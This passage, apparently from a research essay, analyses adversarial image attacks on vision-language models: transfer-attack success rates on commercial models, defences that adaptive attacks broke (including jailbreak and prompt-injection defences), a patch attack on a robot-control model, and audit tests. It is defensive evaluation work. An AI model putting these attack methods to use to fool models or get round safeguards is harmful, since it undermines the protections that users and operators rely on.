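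The results for GPT-6 Luna in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* show how much a lower bound can change. All these tests used 100 image pairs and a budget of 16.

| Attack | Success rate on GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 24% |
| MPCAttack | 49% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack's surrogates | 81% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two added non-CLIP surrogates | 83% |

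Luna would have looked highly resistant if it had been tested only with M-Attack. The surrogate models explain only part of the rise in success rates, since the rates for MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 differed by 32 points in a comparison where both used the same five surrogates.

The highest figure in such a table is uncertain. M-Attack-V2's rate on Luna varied widely between runs, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to set the minimum too high. M-Attack-V2's 61% on 1,000 pairs is a safer minimum than 83%.

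A bound also holds only for the kind of picture tested. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude 3.7 67% of the time when the originals were everyday photographs, 73% when they were overhead images of the ground, and 83% when they were chest X-rays. The original M-Attack succeeded 37%, 48% and 31% of the time on the same three kinds. More computation doesn't always help the attacker, either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with celebrity portraits, Gemini 3.1 Pro was easiest to fool after 10,000 steps and slightly harder after that, presumably because the images had begun to fit the surrogates too closely.

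### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Researchers have often concluded that a defence was strong when the attack used to test it was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and whose developers had argued that they withstood attackers with full access to the model.

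Seven of the nine defences worked by hiding the gradient, which an attacker's program uses to work out how to change the picture. For example, a system might round every colour value to a multiple of 32 before the model processes the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the program can't tell which changes would help fool the model. The model is still vulnerable, because a slightly larger change can cross a rounding boundary and fool it.

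Athalye and colleagues used attacks that allowed for this, and reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% on six of the seven defences and to 55% on the seventh. Standard adversarial training, which was not among the seven, kept 47% accuracy on small colour images against attacks with a budget of about 8, and the results were consistent with its developers' claims.

Hidden gradients can't explain the low transfer scores of Claude 4 or GPT-6, because a transfer attack never calculates anything on the tested model. This history is relevant more generally because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

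Testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, became much more common after 2018, but it still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen newer defences. Nearly all the developers had tested their own defence this way, yet the researchers got around all thirteen. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single method worked on all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

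Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that relied on more careful prompting let through as few as 1% of attacks from a standard collection but over 95% of adaptive attacks. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, criticise the common practice of testing defences on a fixed set of known attacks.

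Images made on public surrogates and shown to every commercial model are also a fixed set. A low attack success rate on them could reflect real robustness, since adversarial training has survived repeated attempts to break it, or no defence at all. Tramèr and colleagues could reduce most of the defended models they studied to the accuracy of ordinary ones.

### How much one result should change a judgement

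Results can still favour one explanation over another without proving either. Suppose attacks on a model have a low success rate for exactly one of two reasons, which are equally likely at the start: its encoder differs from the surrogates, or the company secretly used adversarial training. Researchers then switch surrogates, and the success rate becomes high.

The numbers here are invented. Say this would happen 60% of the time if the cause were a mismatched encoder and 10% of the time if it were hidden training. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

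new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under mismatch ÷ chance under hidden training)

The old odds are 1 to 1, and 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 1 in favour of mismatch, a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%. If someone initially thought hidden training was four times as likely as mismatch, their new odds would be 6 to 4 in favour of mismatch, or 60%.

Repeating a similar test adds less evidence than the first test did. If another pair of surrogates with the same patch size also fooled the model, it would probably succeed for the same reason as the first pair, so the second result would be largely predictable from the first. Multiplying the odds by six again, to 36 to 1 (97%), would therefore overstate the probability.

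The larger problem is the assumption that there is only one cause. A company could have adversarially trained an encoder that also differs from the surrogates in other ways. The next table allows for this and starts with all four combinations of the two causes equally likely. The chances are again invented, and those for each cause alone are the same as before.

| Actual cause | Starting probability | Chance of the result | New probability |
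|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Mismatch only | 25% | 60% | 57.1% |
| Hidden training only | 25% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Both | 25% | 30% | 28.6% |

Each new probability is the starting probability times the chance of the result, divided by the sum of those products across all four rows. The probability of a mismatch, with or without training, is again 86%. But the probability of hidden training is now 38%, up from 14% when the causes excluded each other. So strong evidence for a mismatched encoder is only weak evidence against adversarial training.

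When two causes make a model more resistant to an attack, there may be no single answer to how much each contributes. For example, an attack might fool a model 95% of the time with neither cause present, 60% with mismatch alone, 70% with hidden training alone and 29% with both. Together, the causes lower the rate by 66 points, but each one's share depends on which is added first. Adding mismatch first lowers the rate by 35 points, and adding training then lowers it by another 31. In the opposite order, training accounts for 25 points and mismatch for 41.

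### Adversarial training as a source of mismatch

The two causes also overlap, because adversarial training can itself make a model unlike the usual surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some with defences such as adversarial training. The table shows how much the attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8, raised the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Of the three defended surrogates they tried, the table uses the one with middling robustness.

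| Surrogate | Ordinary tested models | Defended tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Defended | 20.9 points | 9.0 points |

Attacks on defended models did more than three times as much damage when the surrogate was also defended. Testing with only ordinary surrogates would have overstated the defended models' resistance, and Fenaux and colleagues note that existing benchmarks use no others. Most of the resistance was still real, at least against these attacks, since 9.0 points is far below 71.4.

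### Whether secrecy protects a defence

A company might keep its training secret so that attackers don't know which surrogate models to use. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate the value of this secrecy. In their game, the company chooses whether to defend its model, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The table gives the tested model's error rate under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 4.

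| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company has to reveal its choice, its best option is to defend the model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%.

If the choice stays secret, the company can do slightly better by being unpredictable. Let q be the probability that it leaves the model undefended. The company picks q so that the attacker does equally well with either surrogate:

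58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 6.40 ÷ 29.72 ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. The company's result is 0.34 points better with secrecy than without it.

Across all nine attacks and both image datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict they measured is tiny, and a company benefits from secrecy in this game only if it sometimes releases an undefended model.

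The game covers only whether a defence exists. Details of the encoder could help an attacker much more, given how much the choice of surrogates mattered for Claude 3.7. So a company has some security reason to hide which encoder it uses, but much less to hide whether it trained that encoder on adversarial images.

### A warning from token counts

As long as companies disclose so little about training, outsiders have to learn how each possible cause affects results from models whose training is public, then hope that commercial models follow the same pattern. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) shows how this kind of inference can fail even on a much simpler question. Chen tested whether outsiders can tell that two models belong to the same family from the number of tokens each reports for the same texts.

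A hidden instruction that a provider adds to every request raises all the token counts by the same amount, so Chen looked at the differences between two models' counts. Suppose three texts come to 10, 14 and 21 tokens on one model and 17, 21 and 28 on another. The difference is 7 each time, so the pair scores 1. If the last count were 30, only two of the three differences would match, and the score would be 0.67. Chen's test used 30 texts and repeated every comparison three times.

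On the 12 pairs of models used to develop the method, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and every other pair at most 0.53. Chen fixed the dividing line at 0.725 and then applied it to 12 new pairs, only six of which gave usable results. Among those six, the method correctly identified two of the four same-family pairs and rejected both pairs from different families.

The two missed pairs were versions of Qwen 3.8 and of DeepSeek V4. The companies might have changed how the models split text into tokens or how they wrap each request, but we can't tell which from the counts. The score detects a shared way of handling text, which often but not always coincides with belonging to the same family. Similarly, a transfer score detects similarity to the surrogates, which may or may not coincide with a lack of adversarial training.

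Chen also distinguished a mismatch from a missing measurement. When a provider limited the number of requests or left out token counts, the study excluded the affected pairs instead of scoring them as zero. Image studies that count a refusal as a failed attack don't make this distinction.

Researchers proposed most explanations of the gaps between Claude, GPT and Gemini after seeing the scores. For a fairer test, they would state in advance what each explanation predicts for a model that nobody has attacked yet. They would also need many more models than Chen's six usable pairs, which are so few that the method's true detection rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 85%.

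### Tests that could separate the causes

The table lists results that would favour each explanation. "Training in conduct" means teaching the model to refuse or to be wary of odd pictures.

| Test | Encoder mismatch | Adversarial training | Training in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the surrogates | Some ordinary surrogates succeed often | Only adversarially trained surrogates gain ground | Refusals and warnings persist with every set |
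| Score refusals separately | Failures are mostly correct descriptions | Failures are mostly correct descriptions | Failures are mostly refusals or warnings |
| Compare versions that share an encoder | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Scores change with later training |
| Train open models that differ in one respect | A different ordinary encoder resists | Only the adversarially trained copy resists | The copy trained in conduct resists |
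| Attack with white-box access | Small changes succeed easily | Small changes mostly fail | Perception shifts but the answer doesn't report it |

Outsiders can already vary the surrogate models, and the rise in attack success on Claude 3.7 is what we would expect from a mismatch between surrogates and target. Adding adversarially trained surrogates, which the M-Attack comparisons didn't include, would make the test much more informative. Fenaux and colleagues found that replacing an ordinary surrogate with a defended one greatly reduced the damage to ordinary models and increased the damage to defended ones. If GPT-6 became easier to fool with such surrogates while Gemini became harder, hidden adversarial training at OpenAI would be considerably more likely.

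The pattern might not carry over to commercial models, because the tests used classifiers and counted any wrong label as a success. It also had an exception in the LGV attack, which fooled ordinary models very often even when it used defended surrogates. LGV trains the surrogate further before using it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect this removes the defence.

If adversarial images from every surrogate model fail, the cause is still unknown, because a model can resist transferred images and still be easy to attack directly, as the guard models were.

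Separating refusals from other failures requires little more than better record-keeping. For each altered picture, researchers can note whether the model reported the target, described the original correctly, made some other mistake, gave a vague answer, mentioned tampering or refused. They can also show the model the real target images with the same question and judge. If the model would treat a successful alteration just like the real target, then:

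P(shift) ≈ success rate on altered images ÷ success rate on real target images

For the imaginary models, this gives 0.29 ÷ 0.95, or about 31%, for the one unlike the surrogates and 0.29 ÷ 0.30, or about 97%, for the one that often refuses. Zhang and colleagues ran this control when they disguised public figures as computer-generated people. The image generator accepted every request with a real target image, so refusals unrelated to the alteration can't explain why the attack failed on 14% of the altered images. The estimate is too low if a model detects tampering and responds more cautiously only to altered images, so researchers need to record any remarks about tampering separately.

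Comparing versions that share an encoder would show whether later training matters. Evidence from open models suggests that the encoder matters more than the language model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks on OpenVLA, a public model that controls a robot. The attacker places a visible patch in a picture instead of slightly changing the whole picture. The researchers made the patches using two other models. Both share OpenVLA's language model, but only one also shares its vision encoder.

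Depending on the version of the attack, the robot completed 33% to 41% of its tasks with patches from the model that shares both parts, and 44% to 45% with patches from the other model. The difference ranged from about 4 to 11 points, so the shared encoder helped the attacker in every version, but sometimes only a little. OpenVLA is also a direct descendant of the model that shares both parts, so other similarities between them may have contributed.

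For commercial models, outsiders have to guess which versions share an encoder. Patch-size measurements can rule out some matches but can't confirm one, since different encoders may use the same patch size. A company could easily run the comparison by testing one model before and after its safety training. A large fall in the attack success rate would show that the safety training matters, provided the company had left the encoder unchanged. If the rate stayed the same, the cause of the resistance would lie in the encoder, but it would still be unclear whether that cause was adversarial training or some ordinary difference.

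Open models allow the cleanest experiment, because researchers can train several copies and change one thing at a time. One copy could receive adversarial training, another only refusal training, and a third an ordinary encoder with different patches or data. Tests of LLaVA with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP already provide part of this comparison. It would help to add a copy trained only to refuse. If that copy still described altered pictures as the target just as often, refusal training would be a poor explanation for low scores on description tests. Such experiments would measure how large an effect each cause can have and replace the invented probabilities in the Bayesian example with measured ones, but they can't show what a particular company did.

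An auditor with white-box access could come closest to settling that by attacking the encoder directly and comparing the result with the transfer score. If direct attacks with a budget of 2 or 4 almost always worked on a model that had resisted transferred images, the resistance would have come mainly from mismatch. If they mostly failed, the encoder itself would probably be robust. The auditor could also check whether an altered image's encoding had moved towards the target even when the model's answer didn't mention it.

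The auditor would have to check that the direct attack was working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that it isn't, such as transfer attacks outperforming direct ones, or the success rate not rising when the attacker is allowed to change the image more. Researchers later treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist doesn't cover every case and so can't be conclusive. An audit would therefore need attacks tailored to the model, and a failed attack would still be weaker evidence than a successful one.

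Training records would show whether the company trained the encoder on adversarial images, which no attack can show directly. They wouldn't show how much that training contributed to the model's resistance. To measure that, the auditor would need to run the same transferred and direct attacks on the encoder and on either a copy saved before the adversarial training or a similar encoder trained without it.
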